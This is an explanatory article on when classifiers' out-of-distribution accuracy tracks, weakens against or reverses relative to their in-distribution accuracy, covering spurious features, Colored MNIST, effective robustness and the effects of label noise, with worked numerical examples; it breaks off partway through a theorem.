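# When out-of-distribution accuracy stops tracking in-distribution accuracy

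## How in-distribution and out-of-distribution accuracy are compared

A classifier is a machine-learning model that assigns each input, such as a photograph, one of a fixed set of labels. Developers usually report its in-distribution (ID) accuracy, which is how often it is right on data from the same distribution as the training data but held out of training. In practice, the model is often used on data from a different distribution, such as data from a new hospital, site or year. Its accuracy on that data is its out-of-distribution (OOD) accuracy, which is usually lower.

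Nobody can collect labelled data from every place where a model might be used, so it matters whether ID accuracy predicts OOD accuracy. On many image datasets, models with higher ID accuracy also have higher OOD accuracy, often along a nearly straight line. Researchers call this pattern accuracy on the line or the linear trend. On other datasets the relationship is weak or missing, and on some it reverses, so that the models with the highest ID accuracy have the lowest OOD accuracy.

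A classifier that tells cows from camels, an example from Stanford HAI's *Better Benchmarks for Safety-Critical AI Applications*, shows how a reversal could come about. Most photographs of cows show pasture and most photographs of camels show desert sand, so a classifier can get the label from the shape of the animal or from the ground under it. Either method works on held-out photographs from the same collection. On photographs of cows on a beach, a classifier that uses shape would still be right, but one that uses the ground would mistake the cows for camels.

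Shape is a core feature here, meaning that its relation to the label is the same before and after the shift. A spurious feature, such as the ground, predicts the label in training but is absent, uninformative or reversed afterwards. Whether a feature is core or spurious depends on the two distributions as well as the feature. If the new photographs came from another farm with green fields, grass would still be decent evidence for cows.

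Ordinary training does not distinguish between the two kinds of feature. It uses empirical risk minimization (ERM), which adjusts the model to minimize its average loss, a numerical penalty for bad predictions, on the training data. The model can therefore learn any feature that lowers the loss. More data from the same source does not necessarily help. *Breaking Correlation Shift via Conditional Invariant Regularizer* (2022) proves that a model with the lowest possible expected loss on its training distribution can be nearly perfect there and still fail on another distribution.

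### One point per model

The standard experiment compares many models at once. Miller, Taori and colleagues (2021), in *Accuracy on the Line*, carried it out in three steps:

1. Train a set of models on samples from one distribution, varying the architecture, the size of the training set, the optimization algorithm and the seed (the number that fixes the random choices of one training run, such as initial weights and data order).
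2. Test every model on two test sets, one from the training distribution and one from the shifted distribution.
3. Draw a scatter plot with ID accuracy on the horizontal axis, OOD accuracy on the vertical axis, and one point for each model.

A model that is equally accurate on both distributions lies on the diagonal. Most models lie below it. A developer can tell from the shape that the points form together, rather than from how far below the diagonal they lie, whether a ranking of models by ID accuracy carries over to the new data.

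Older theory gave little reason to expect any particular shape. Its guarantees typically take the form

|acc_D(f) − acc_D′(f)| ≤ d(D, D′),

where f is a model, D and D′ are the two distributions, and d is some measure of the distance between them. An inequality like this keeps the points inside a band around the diagonal. Within the band they could fall anywhere, and for a large shift the band is wide.

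### The probit scale

Miller and colleagues plotted both axes on the probit scale, which replaces an accuracy p with Φ⁻¹(p), where Φ is the cumulative distribution function of the standard normal distribution. An accuracy of 50% becomes 0, 84% becomes about 1, and 97.7% becomes about 2. The scale stretches accuracies near 0% and 100%, so the nine points from 90% to 99% cover 1.05 units, compared with 0.23 for the nine points from 50% to 59%.

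The reason for the stretching is that accuracy has a floor and a ceiling. A straight line on ordinary axes, unless it happens to end in the corner, runs into one of them and can only hold over a limited range. On the probit scale both axes run from minus infinity to plus infinity, and a linear trend takes the form

Φ⁻¹(OOD accuracy) = slope × Φ⁻¹(ID accuracy) + intercept.

If the slope is 1 and the intercept is −0.5, a model's predicted OOD accuracy is its ID accuracy converted to the probit scale, reduced by 0.5, and converted back.

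| ID accuracy | On the probit scale | After subtracting 0.5 | OOD accuracy | Drop in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 0.84 | 0.34 | 63% | 17 |
| 90% | 1.28 | 0.78 | 78% | 12 |
| 95% | 1.64 | 1.14 | 87% | 8 |

The drop from in-distribution (ID) to out-of-distribution (OOD) accuracy shrinks as models improve, even though the shift is the same for all of them. A model with 95% ID accuracy scores about nine points higher OOD than one with 90%. On ordinary axes, these models would lie on a curve that gets steeper. Someone who looked only at the shrinking drop might conclude that the better models are especially robust, when they are just further along the same trend.

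The trend is present even without the transformation. When Miller and colleagues compared scalings on two of their dataset pairs, R², the share of the variation in OOD accuracy that the fitted line accounts for, was 0.98 on ordinary axes and 1.0 on the probit scale. The fit was equally good on the logit scale, which uses the logarithm of the odds.

### What the 2021 experiments found

Linear trends first appeared in studies that rebuilt well-known test sets by repeating the original collection procedure. The rebuilt sets were unintentionally harder. A standard network's accuracy is 8 to 9 points lower on CIFAR-10.1 than on the dataset it reproduces, CIFAR-10, a collection of small colour photographs in ten classes. Yet when models' accuracies on the old and new sets were plotted against each other, they fell almost perfectly on a line. Miller and colleagues tested how widely this trend held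 beyond reproductions. They trained more than 3,000 models and ran about 100,000 evaluations, including some at intermediate stages of training. Besides modern neural networks, the models included nearest neighbours, random forests, support vector machines and logistic regression. The table gives most of the dataset pairs on which they reported a clear trend.

| Training data | Shifted test data | What changed | Models | R² on the probit scale |
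|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-10.1 | test set rebuilt | 1,060 | 0.995 |
| CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-10.2 | test set rebuilt again | 1,060 | 0.997 |
| CIFAR-10 | CINIC-10 | images from another source | 949 | 0.991 |
| CIFAR-10 | STL-10 | images from another source | 456 | 0.995 |
| CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-10-C Fog | artificial fog | 790 | 0.990 |
| CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-10-C Brightness | altered brightness | 519 | 0.940 |
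| ImageNet (photographs in 1,000 classes) | ImageNet-V2 | test set rebuilt | 219 | 0.996 |
| FMoW-WILDS (satellite images, 2002–2013) | FMoW-WILDS, 2016–2018 | later years, scored on the worst region | 162 | 0.984 |
| YCB-Objects (rendered household objects) | YCB-Objects with new textures | background material | 39 | 0.975 |

The trend also held across different types of model and ways of training them. Miller and colleagues tested three model families of very different strength: ridge regression on raw pixels, a random-features model, and a ResNet, a common type of deep network. They varied the hyperparameters (settings such as learning rate and model size), tested the ResNets after each of 350 passes through the data, and cut the CIFAR-10 training set from 50,000 images to as few as 1,000. Each change moved models along the same line, and R² stayed at about 0.99. A half-trained large network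 had about the same OOD accuracy as a fully trained weak one with the same ID accuracy. They saw the same pattern on CINIC-10, the fog images and the satellite images.

The very high R² values call for some caution, because R² rises with the range the points cover for a given amount of scatter around the line, and these plots run from crude pixel classifiers to strong networks. The line is much less useful for choosing between models half a point apart than an R² of 0.997 suggests. Miller and colleagues also stated the claim in a form that avoids this problem. They said a pair of distributions has the "correlation property" for a family of models if a fixed function of ID accuracy predicts every model's OOD accuracy to within some tolerance. For the shift from CIFAR-10 to CIFAR-10.1 and others like it, they conjectured a tolerance of one percentage point for all models trained by ERM, but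 noted that their experiments supported this without proving it.

Where out-of-distribution accuracy tracks in-distribution accuracy, a developer can find the best model for the shifted data by picking the one with the highest accuracy on the in-distribution test set, without needing any shifted data. But the 2021 experiments already included exceptions, among them some kinds of image noise, tissue slides from a new hospital, and an early version of a wildlife-camera dataset.

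Later work has been more sceptical about what the regularity means. According to *Aggregation Hides Out-of-Distribution Generalization Failures from Spurious Correlations* (Salaudeen, Zhang and colleagues, 2025), many readers took it as a sign that spurious features do little damage in practice. *Are Domain Generalization Benchmarks with Accuracy on the Line Misspecified?* argues that benchmarks with a clean trend leave out the harmful shifts in spurious features. If so, the trend partly reflects which shifted data people happened to collect. *DeconDTN-Toolkit* (2026) still treats the trend as a useful heuristic for choosing models, though one that some benchmarks do not support.

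### Effective robustness

A linear trend also changes what it means for a model to be robust. *Measuring Robustness to Natural Distribution Shifts in Image Classification* (Taori, Dave and colleagues, 2020) gives an example with two models. The first has 80% accuracy on the standard test set and 75% on the shifted one, and the second has 90% and 76%. The second model is slightly better on the shifted data, but it loses 14 points while the first loses 5. Its small advantage may come entirely from being a better classifier in general.

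To separate the two, they defined effective robustness as

ρ(f) = acc₂(f) − β(acc₁(f)),

where acc₁ and acc₂ are a model's accuracies on the standard and shifted test sets, and β(x) is the shifted accuracy to expect from an ordinary model with standard accuracy x. They estimated β by fitting a line, on logit axes, to 78 ImageNet models trained without any special technique for robustness. A model on the line has an effective robustness of zero. If β were the line with slope 1 and intercept −0.5 from the earlier table, the model with 80% and 75% would lie about 12 points above expectation, and the model with 90% and 76% about 2 points below.

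High effective robustness is not enough to make a model worth using. Taori and colleagues tested models trained on images altered to fool them, measuring accuracy on the worst frame in short video clips. These models averaged 6.7 percentage points above the baseline, but the ResNet-50 versions were 8.5 points less accurate on the shifted frames than a ResNet-50 without this training. Taori and colleagues therefore use effective robustness together with "relative robustness", the change in accuracy on shifted data that a technique produces.

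Miller and colleagues point to an even easier way to score above the line, which is to replace some of a good model's answers with random labels. With ten classes and the line from the earlier table, a model with 95% ID and 87% OOD accuracy would score about 52% and 49% if it guessed at random half the time. The line predicts only 33% OOD accuracy for an ordinary model with 52% ID accuracy, so the altered model has about 16 points of effective robustness. Comparisons of effective robustness are therefore most meaningful between models whose ID accuracies are similar and high enough to be useful.

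### Five patterns and what they mean for choosing a model

Some plots have no line from which to measure deviations. *Assaying Out-Of-Distribution Generalization in Transfer Learning* (Wenzel, Simon-Gabriel and colleagues, 2022) described four typical patterns. *ID and OOD Performance Are Sometimes Inversely Correlated on Real-world Datasets* (Teney, Oh and colleagues, 2022) added a falling line and interpreted each pattern.

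When the points form a rising line, picking the model with the highest ID accuracy is the right policy. Teney and colleagues associate this pattern with mild shifts, such as new photographs of cows and camels in their usual surroundings. The line may lie well below the diagonal, in which case the chosen model is much less accurate on the new data than on ID data but can still be the best one available.

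A vertical line means that the models have nearly the same ID accuracy, often close to 100%, but very different OOD accuracy. This is a symptom of underspecification, where many models reach the same ID accuracy in different ways and so perform differently on shifted data. For example, one cow classifier may use the animal's shape and another the ground, yet both score about the same on the ID test set. Choosing between them by ID accuracy is in effect choosing at random. Getting a good model requires further information, such as some labelled data from the new setting or knowledge of the task built into the model.

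A flat line near chance accuracy means that nothing the models learned carries over to the shifted data. Which model is chosen hardly matters, and a rise in ID accuracy from 70% to 95% may create false confidence because it doesn't improve accuracy on that data.

Sometimes the points show no trend, with models spread widely along both axes. Teney and colleagues also attribute this to underspecification, on tasks hard enough that training runs often settle on different mediocre solutions. The model with the highest ID accuracy is then no more likely than any other to do well on the new data.

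A falling line shows an inverse correlation, in which models with higher ID accuracy have lower OOD accuracy. The more a classifier relies on grass and sand, the better it does on the original photographs and the worse it does on photographs that swap the backgrounds. Teney and colleagues call the underlying condition misspecification, because the ERM objective conflicts with the goal of doing well on the shifted data. Selecting models by ID accuracy then favors those with the worst OOD accuracy, and improving OOD accuracy requires giving up some ID accuracy.

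A single plot can combine these shapes. In some experiments by Teney and colleagues, OOD accuracy rises with ID accuracy up to a point and then falls, so selecting models for higher ID accuracy helps at first and then hurts. R² can mislead because it doesn't distinguish a rising trend from a falling one. Salaudeen and colleagues instead use the signed Pearson correlation, and they classify a trend as positive above 0.3, inverse below −0.3, and weak in between.

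The choice of models matters as much as the choice of statistic. If researchers keep only the models with the highest ID accuracy, as is common when tuning, the plot shrinks to a thin vertical strip. It would then not show OOD accuracy falling as ID accuracy rises, even if that trend held across the full set of models.

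## Mathematical models in which the correlation weakens or reverses

A classifier with only two features can produce most of the patterns in the previous section. Suppose the label is +1 for a cow and −1 for a camel, and the classifier receives a shape score (the core feature) and a ground score (the spurious feature) for each photograph. In the training distribution, each score equals the label plus its own normally distributed noise with variance 1. A typical cow scores about +1 on both, but noise sometimes pushes one of its scores below zero.

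The classifier adds the shape score to w times the ground score and answers "cow" if the total is positive. For a cow, the total has mean 1 + w and variance 1 + w². It is positive with probability Φ((1 + w)/√(1 + w²)), and by symmetry the classifier is right about camels equally often. This is a special case of a formula that Miller and colleagues derived for linear classifiers on Gaussian data.

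After the shift, the shape score behaves as before. If the new photographs swap the backgrounds, the ground score of a cow has mean −1. If the backgrounds have nothing to do with the animal, it has mean 0. The three accuracies are therefore

- ID: Φ((1 + w)/√(1 + w²))
- OOD, ground reversed: Φ((1 − w)/√(1 + w²))
- OOD, ground without signal: Φ(1/√(1 + w²))

| Weight on the ground, w | ID accuracy | OOD accuracy, reversed | OOD accuracy, no signal |
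|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 84.1% | 84.1% | 84.1% |
| 0.5 | 91.0% | 67.3% | 81.4% |
| 1 | 92.1% | 50.0% | 76.0% |

Across these three models, ID accuracy rises while OOD accuracy falls under either shift. The reversal lowers OOD accuracy more, but even a ground score without signal lowers it by 8 points, because the classifier still adds that score's noise to the total.

The ID optimum is w = 1 because the two scores are equally reliable and their errors are independent. With unlimited data, ordinary training (ERM) would converge to this value and reach only chance accuracy on the swapped backgrounds.

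Near the optimum, ID accuracy hardly depends on w. Between w = 0.75 and w = 1.25, it stays between 91.9% and 92.1%, while accuracy on the swapped backgrounds falls from 58% to 44%. With 10,000 test photographs, the sampling error is about 0.3 points, so a developer could not rank these models by ID accuracy. On a plot of OOD accuracy against ID accuracy, they would form a nearly vertical line, while models spread between w = 0 and w = 1 would form a falling curve under the same shift.

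### What varies among the models

The same shift can also make out-of-distribution accuracy rise with in-distribution accuracy. Suppose every model gives the ground the same weight, w = 0.5, but the models differ in how well they distinguish the animals' shapes. The shape score now has mean m for a cow and −m for a camel, and m is larger for better models.

| Clarity of the shape score, m | ID accuracy | OOD accuracy, reversed |
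|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 81.4% | 50.0% |
| 1 | 91.0% | 67.3% |
| 1.5 | 96.3% | 81.4% |
| 2 | 98.7% | 91.0% |

On the probit scale, every model's OOD accuracy is its ID accuracy minus 2w/√(1 + w²), which is 0.89 here, so the points fall exactly on a line with slope 1. The sign of the correlation therefore depends on what varies among the models as well as on the shift. A real collection of models probably varies in both respects, and the plot depends on which variation is larger. Models that follow a clean linear trend may still rely on the spurious feature, which lowers the OOD accuracy of every model in this table.

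Miller and colleagues proved a more general result about when a line appears. In their setting there are d features, and each class is a round Gaussian cloud. The shift multiplies the class means and the noise by fixed factors and also moves the means in some direction Δ. For a linear classifier this gives

Φ⁻¹(OOD accuracy) = s × Φ⁻¹(ID accuracy) + c × (component of Δ along the classifier's weights),

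where s and c are the same for all classifiers. If Δ is a random direction, independent of the classifiers, and d is large, then Δ is almost perpendicular to each classifier's weights. The last term nearly vanishes, at a rate of 1/√d, and the models lie close to a line with slope s. In a simulation with 100,000 features, nearest-neighbour classifiers followed the same line, although the proof covers only linear ones.

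Swapping the backgrounds violates the independence condition. It moves the class means along the feature that the models learned to use, so the last term is large and changes with w. Miller and colleagues broke the linear trend in their simulation in a similar way, by pointing Δ directly against the weights of one chosen classifier. A Δ of length only 0.03 was enough. Its component along those weights is about ten times as large as that of a typical random vector of length 1.

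They also broke the linear correlation by adding a few training examples from a third distribution that resembled the shifted one, which raised OOD accuracy and lowered ID accuracy. In another variant, relevant to images with added noise, they changed the covariance of the noise instead of the means.

### When the spurious feature only becomes noisier

A spurious feature can do harm without reversing or losing its signal. Teney and colleagues showed this for linear regression, where the model predicts a number y instead of a class. Their data follow two equations:

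y = γᵀx_inv + ε_inv

x_spu = y·**1** + α ∘ ε_spu

Here x_inv is the vector of core features, x_spu is the vector of spurious features, and the two ε terms are independent noise. The symbol **1** is a vector of ones, and ∘ is elementwise multiplication. The two distributions have the same weights γ and differ only in α, which controls the amount of noise in each spurious feature.

An example with one core feature and one spurious feature shows the mechanism. Let y be the core feature plus noise of variance 1, and let the spurious feature be y plus independent noise of variance 1. A regression on the core feature alone has a mean squared error of 1 in both distributions. The best ID regression on both features takes their average, which cuts the error to 0.5. If the variance of the spurious noise rises to v after the shift, the error of the average becomes (1 + v)/4. This is worse than using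 the core feature alone when v is greater than 3, and at v = 4 the error is 1.25. The regression gives the spurious feature a weight that suits its ID noise but is too large for the new data.

The cow classifier with w = 1 behaves the same way. If the ground score keeps its mean but its noise variance rises from 1 to 4, accuracy falls from 92.1% to 81.4%, below the 84.1% of a classifier that ignores the ground.

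Teney and colleagues' theorem compares a regression on any set of features with a regression on the same set plus one spurious feature. The extra feature always lowers ID loss. It changes OOD loss through several terms. Some can lower the loss, because the feature may still carry information about y, but one always raises it and grows with the square of the change in the feature's noise variance. If that change is large enough, this term outweighs the others and OOD loss rises. The proof is more reliable than the theorem's displayed inequalities, which subtract the losses in the wrong order and use coefficients fitted to OOD data. The proof uses coefficients fitted to ID data, as a developer would have to.

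A theorem of this kind proves that an inverse correlation is possible and gives a sufficient condition for it, but it can't show how often real shifts meet that condition, which depends on the new data and the features that trained models use. In the published version of their paper, Teney and colleagues moved the analysis to an appendix and called the theoretical possibility "quite obvious". They thought it more important to ask whether such cases occur in real data, and wrote that how often they do is difficult to estimate.

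### The size of the shift

Teney and colleagues also proposed that the size of the shift determines which pattern appears. Their reasoning is that a larger shift makes more of the learned features spurious. They matched each pattern to an example:

| Shift | Typical pattern | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Mild | Rising line | ImageNet to ImageNet-V2 |
| Larger | Vertical line or no clear trend | Sketches to photographs (PACS) |
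| Larger still | Falling line | Tissue slides from a new hospital (WILDS-Camelyon17) |
| Extreme | Flat line at low accuracy | Infographics to quick drawings (DomainNet) |

The two-feature classifier reproduces part of this ordering. Suppose the ground score of a cow has mean k after the shift, so that k = 1 means no change and k = −1 means a full reversal. OOD accuracy is Φ((1 + kw)/√(1 + w²)), which rises with w until w = k and then falls. ID accuracy keeps rising until w = 1.

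With k = 0.9, almost everything that improves ID accuracy also improves OOD accuracy. With k = 0.5, OOD accuracy is 84.1% at w = 0, 86.8% at w = 0.5 and 85.6% at w = 1, so a plot of these models would rise and then fall. At k = 0 or below, any positive weight on the ground lowers OOD accuracy. If the shape score lost its signal too, every model would score 50% OOD and the points would form a flat line.

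The size of a shift doesn't determine the pattern by itself, however. In the examples above, a full reversal gave a falling curve, a vertical line or a rising line, depending on the models. In Miller and colleagues' setting, a small shift chosen to target the classifiers breaks the line, even though a large shift in a direction unrelated to them does not. Teney and colleagues call their ordering "rather informal". They also don't measure the size of the four shifts separately from the patterns, so a developer can't yet use the ordering to predict which pattern to expect on a new dataset.

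### The strength of the correlation in training

The models so far fix the training data and vary the shift. *Accuracy on the Curve* (Liang, Mao and colleagues, 2023) instead varies how strongly the spurious features predict the label in training. Its simulated training data contain a majority group, in which the spurious features agree with the label, and a minority group, in which they predict the opposite label. In the cow example, the majority would be cows on pasture and the minority cows on sand.

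Liang and colleagues trained logistic regressions with many hyperparameter settings on 3,000 simulated examples and plotted accuracy on the minority group against accuracy on the majority group. The points formed a curve, which they call a "moon shape". The curve bent further when they raised the majority's share from 50% to 90%, and when they raised the number of spurious features from 10 to 50 alongside 100 core features.

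Once the simulated models had finished training, their accuracy was near 100% on both groups and the curve disappeared. In the experiments with real images, the curve persisted after most models had converged. The simulation may therefore explain how the curve arises during training, but not why it persists on real images.

Liang and colleagues also proved an exact formula for the gap in accuracy between the two groups, using a different set of assumptions:

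gap = [P(Y=1)P(Y=0) / (P(Z=1)P(Z=0))] × |π₁ − π₀| × |TPR − TNR|

Y is the label and Z is the group. π₁ and π₀ are the shares of each class that belong to the majority group, so their difference measures the spurious correlation. TPR and TNR are the classifier's accuracies on the two classes. Suppose photographs are split evenly between cows and camels and between the two groups, with 90% of the cows and 10% of the camels in the first group. A classifier that is right on 95% of cows and 85% of camels then scores 94% on the first group and 86% on the second, a gap of 8 points. Halving |π₁ − π₀| would halve this gap.

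The formula assumes that cows look the same in both groups and that camels do too. The classifier then can't use the background, and the gap arises only because the groups contain different proportions of an easier and a harder class. If the classifier were equally accurate on both classes, the gap would be zero however strong the correlation. The theorem therefore doesn't cover a classifier that mistakes a cow for a camel because of the sand.

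### Spurious features that add no information

In the two-feature example, the ground is independent evidence about the animal, so even a classifier with unlimited ID data should use it. Bombari and Mondelli (2025), in *Spurious Correlations in High Dimensional Regression*, analysed spurious features that add nothing to the core features. The label is a linear function of the core features plus noise, and the spurious features predict it only because they are correlated with the core ones. Bombari and Mondelli attribute a model's use of such features to regularization. Nagarajan, Andreassen and Neyshabur (2020), in *Understanding the Failure Modes of Out-of-Distribution Generalization*, trace reliance on spurious features to skews in the training data.

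Bombari and Mondelli study ridge regression, which minimizes the squared error plus a penalty of λ times the sum of the squared weights. To measure how much a model depends on the spurious features, they in effect replace the boat in a picture with an unrelated object, keep the same background, and run the model again. C is the covariance between this new output and the original label. Since the new object is unrelated to the label, any covariance must come from the background.

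The shifted data in their analysis combine objects and backgrounds at random, so the spurious features become uncorrelated with the label, not negatively correlated. With outputs and noise-free labels scaled to mean 0 and variance 1, they prove that the OOD squared loss is at least 2 − 2√(1 − C²). This lower bound is 0.27 for C = 0.5 and 0.8 for C = 0.8. A rising lower bound doesn't prove that the loss itself rises, but they also checked the relationship numerically.

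Without a penalty, and with enough data for a unique solution, C is zero on average, because the regression relies on the core features and gives the spurious ones no systematic weight. A penalty changes this because it penalizes one large weight more than two moderate ones. In an example with one core and one spurious feature, each has variance 1, their correlation is 0.8, and the label equals the core feature. With unlimited data, the weights are 1 and 0 without a penalty. With λ = 0.5 they are about 0.53 and 0.25, so the model relies partly on the spurious feature.

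With unlimited data, the penalty would only make predictions worse. With limited, noisy data, a moderate penalty lowers ID loss because it keeps the model from fitting the noise. Bombari and Mondelli prove that the λ with the lowest ID loss is above zero and lies in a range where C is positive and still increasing with λ. The proof requires enough examples per feature and uncorrelated core features with equal variance. Under these conditions, a developer who raises the penalty from zero to its best ID value lowers ID loss but makes the model more dependent on the background. At very large penalties C returns to zero, but only because all the outputs shrink towards zero, which raises ID loss again.

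Their upper bound on C is also higher when the background is more strongly correlated with the object, and when the background's variation is concentrated in a few directions, which makes it easy to learn. To test the second prediction, they spread the background's variation more evenly in CIFAR-10 pictures of boats and trucks before training, and found that C fell and ID loss rose.

Larger models may have the same problem even without an explicit penalty. Bombari and Mondelli also analysed a random-features model, a network with a fixed random first layer and a trained output layer. When it has far more parameters than training examples, its predictions approach those of ridge regression with a positive penalty, even if the developer sets λ to zero. The size of this hidden penalty depends on the activation function, the nonlinear step between the layers. In their simulation, the penalty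 was about 0.05 for the common tanh function, where C was clearly positive, and about 0.005 for a nearly linear function, where C was close to zero.

Two-layer networks with both layers trained gave a similar result on coloured digits and on the boats and trucks. C stayed substantial with almost no penalty. The theorem doesn't cover networks whose first layer is trained, so this part of the evidence is experimental.

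## Experiments that plant misleading features or wrong labels in training data

In ordinary photographs, researchers don't know exactly how well the background predicts the label, or what else differs between the training and test sets. Some therefore add a misleading feature, such as a colour, to the training images. They choose how often it agrees with the label, then remove it or reverse its correlation with the label in the test images. If nothing else changes and accuracy falls, the planted feature must be the cause. These experiments can't show whether natural datasets contain features this strong, because the researchers set the strength themselves.

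### Colored MNIST

The best-known example is Colored MNIST, from Arjovsky, Bottou and colleagues (2019), in *Invariant Risk Minimization*. It starts from MNIST, a collection of small greyscale images of handwritten digits. *Invariant Risk Minimization Games* (2020) lists the steps:

1. Label the digits 0 to 4 as class 0 and the digits 5 to 9 as class 1.
2. Flip each label with probability 25%. The result is the final label, in training and in testing.
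3. Colour the digit red if its final label is 1 and green if it is 0, but use the wrong colour with a set probability. This probability is 10% in one half of the training data, 20% in the other half, and 90% in the test data.

The shape of the digit therefore predicts the final label 75% of the time in both the training and test data. The colour predicts it an average of 85% of the time in the training data and 10% of the time in the test data. These rates are also the accuracies of a classifier that uses only shape and one that uses only colour.

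| What the classifier uses | ID accuracy | OOD accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Shape only | 75% | 75% |
| Colour only | 85% | 10% |

When shape and colour disagree on ID data, colour is more likely to be right, so the most accurate ID classifier always follows colour and gains nothing from also using shape. *Fishr* (2021) describes the shape-only classifier as the ideal. Arjovsky and colleagues found that ordinary training (ERM) instead produced a model that classified mainly by colour, so its accuracy was high on the training data and below chance on the test data.

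The label flips matter because they make shape a weaker predictor of the label than color. *Empirical or Invariant Risk Minimization?* (2020) includes a version of Colored MNIST in which the digit alone determines the label. ERM's test error on this version fell from 47% with 1,000 training images to 16% with 10,000 and 8% with 60,000, so with enough data ERM mostly learned the shape. For ERM to fail as badly on a natural dataset as on the original Colored MNIST, and for the same reason, the dataset would need a spurious feature that predicts the label better than the core features do.

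### When the core feature is enough

The digit indicated the correct label every time, so the 47% error with 1,000 images still needs explaining. Nagarajan and colleagues studied easy tasks of this kind and traced the failure to two properties of the training data, which they call geometric skew and statistical skew.

They first considered a case in which every cow has a shape score of exactly 1 and every camel has a shape score of −1, while the ground score is 1 or −1 and usually agrees with the label. A max-margin classifier is the linear classifier with the smallest weights that gives every training example a score of at least 1 on the correct side. If the training data contain at least one cow on sand and one camel on grass, this classifier puts a weight of 1 on shape and 0 on the ground, however strongly the ground correlates with the label.

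Nagarajan and colleagues got a different result with real images. They represented each MNIST digit with 50,000 random features, enough for a linear classifier to separate the two classes perfectly, and added one binary "background" feature. In the test data, every image had the background of the opposite class. As they raised the share of training images whose background matched the label from 50% to 100%, the max-margin classifier's OOD accuracy fell steadily.

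Geometric skew explains this. Separating more images takes larger weights. If 900 of 1,000 photographs have the usual background, a classifier that ignores the background needs shape weights large enough to separate all 1,000, while one that uses the background for the 900 needs shape weights large enough only for the other 100. The max-margin classifier uses the combination with the smallest weights overall, which includes the background.

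Let w_all be the smallest core-feature weights that separate all the training examples with a margin of 1, and w_min the smallest that separate only the minority. With κ = ‖w_min‖/‖w_all‖ and a spurious feature that equals 1 or −1, the weight on the spurious feature satisfies

1 − 2√κ ≤ w_sp ≤ 1/κ − 1.

If κ is 0.04, this weight is at least 0.6. Reversing the background then changes the score by at least 1.2, which is enough to misclassify any example with the minimum score of 1. If κ is close to 1, the upper bound is close to 0 and the classifier nearly ignores the background. The argument depends on the required weights growing with the size of the training set. Nagarajan and colleagues confirmed this growth on MNIST and CIFAR-10. They didn't explain it, but they suspect that larger samples contain more of the rare, difficult images.

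The theorem covers only linear classifiers, but ResNets had similar problems. In one experiment, Nagarajan and colleagues drew coloured lines on CIFAR-10 images. Each class had its own colouring, which appeared on half of its training images. OOD accuracy fell by about 10 points or more.

In another experiment, Nagarajan and colleagues tinted 99.9% of a set of cat and dog photographs blue and the rest green, regardless of the animal. A ResNet's accuracy fell by at least about 20 points when all the test photographs were green. Their explanation is that the network learned to recognize animals partly from the difference between the blue and green channels, which looks like the original picture in a blue photograph and like its negative in a green one. Only about 20 of the 18,000 training photographs were green, so relying on this difference did little harm in training. The drop in accuracy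 was smaller when 10% of the photographs were green. Checking whether colour predicted the label would not have revealed the problem.

Statistical skew comes from the way gradient descent, the usual training method, changes the weights in small steps. Early in training, every example has about the same loss, so each step follows the average example. If the ground score agrees with the label 90% of the time, the average example has a ground score of 0.8 in the direction of its label, and the ground gains weight. Later steps remove this weight only very slowly. For the cows and camels with exact shape scores, and one common type of loss, Nagarajan and colleagues derived

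w_ground / w_shape = (A − B) / (A + B), with A = ln(1 + 2pt) and B = ln(1 + 2qt),

where p is the rate of agreement, q = 1 − p is the rate of disagreement, and t is the training time. With p = 0.9, the ratio is 0.26 at t = 100, 0.13 at t = 10,000 and 0.08 at t = 1,000,000. With p = 0.5 it is always zero. A ratio of 0.26 is too small for a reversed ground score of −1 to turn a cow into a camel, but a score of −4 would do it.

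To test for statistical skew without geometric skew, one experiment used two copies of every training image, one with the planted feature agreeing with the label and one with it disagreeing. It then duplicated the agreeing copies until they outnumbered the others ten to one. Duplicates don't change which weights separate the data, so any extra reliance on the planted feature must come from how often training uses each copy. Both a simple network on MNIST and a ResNet on CIFAR-10 became more vulnerable to changes in the planted feature.

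Nagarajan and colleagues also proved that linear classifiers don't rely on the spurious feature in these easy tasks when neither skew is present. They expect this reliance to have many other causes in deep networks on harder tasks. Their experiments explain why a network loses OOD accuracy, but don't compare many models to see whether those with higher ID accuracy lose more.

### Memorizing wrong labels

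Sanyal, Hu and colleagues (2024) found in *Accuracy on the wrong line* that out-of-distribution accuracy can fall as in-distribution accuracy rises when models memorize wrong labels in their training data. Large networks often reach 100% accuracy on their training data, which means they have learned any wrong labels too.

They first used their own version of Colored MNIST. The colour was related to the label for 35% of the images in one part of the training data, 70% in the other, and 10% in the test data, where all the labels were correct. At each of four rates of label noise, they trained three-layer networks with widths from 16 to 2,048 until the networks made no errors on the training data. Across the networks, ID and OOD accuracy were positively correlated at the two lower noise rates and negatively correlated at the two higher ones. However, label noise also makes shape a poorer guide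 to the training labels, so this experiment doesn't show that memorization caused this change.

The second experiment is better evidence. It used satellite images from the same source as FMoW-WILDS, which had a clear linear trend in the 2021 experiments. Sanyal and colleagues kept five types of site and chose training images so that 90% followed a fixed pairing between site type and world region. They then corrupted each label with probability 0.5. They kept the original OOD test set, which had later images and no added pairing. They trained about 400 networks, all pretrained on ImageNet, with different architectures, widths, learning rates and regularization.

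| Labels in training | Did the networks memorize them? | Correlation between ID and OOD accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Correct | Yes | Positive |
| Corrupted | Yes | Negative |
| Corrupted | No | Positive, but weaker than with correct labels |

When they corrupted the labels but left out the pairing with regions, the correlation was almost zero. On these images, the reversal needed both the spurious feature and the memorized errors.

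The networks that didn't memorize the labels had stopped training early, had stronger regularization, or were smaller. Early stopping restored the positive trend, though some of these networks differed in other ways that could have contributed. A corruption rate of 0.5 is very high, and the satellite experiment doesn't show how much noise it takes to reverse the trend.

The likely mechanism is easiest to see with a cow photograph that someone has labelled "camel". The shape says cow, so a model that has to answer "camel" must recognize the photograph by something else, such as an irrelevant pattern of pixels. Sanyal and colleagues call irrelevant inputs of this kind nuisance features. Their theorem gives conditions under which a shift in these features causes errors. It considers a linear classifier with weights w, of which K nonzero ones are on nuisance features. The shift adds a random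 amount to each nuisance feature, with mean νᵢ and spread σ, and leaves the core features alone. There are three conditions:

- **Sensitivity.** The K nuisance weights are neither very small nor very large: τ ≤ |wᵢ| ≤ M.
- **Misalignment.** The average shift goes against the weights: −Σwᵢνᵢ / Σ|wᵢ| ≥ γ > 0, summing over the nuisance features.
- **Small margins.** No example that the classifier labels as positive has a score above τγK.

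If C is the highest score, each of these examples then changes to the other class with probability at least 1 − e^(−Γ), where

Γ = K(τγ − C/K)² / (2σ²M²).

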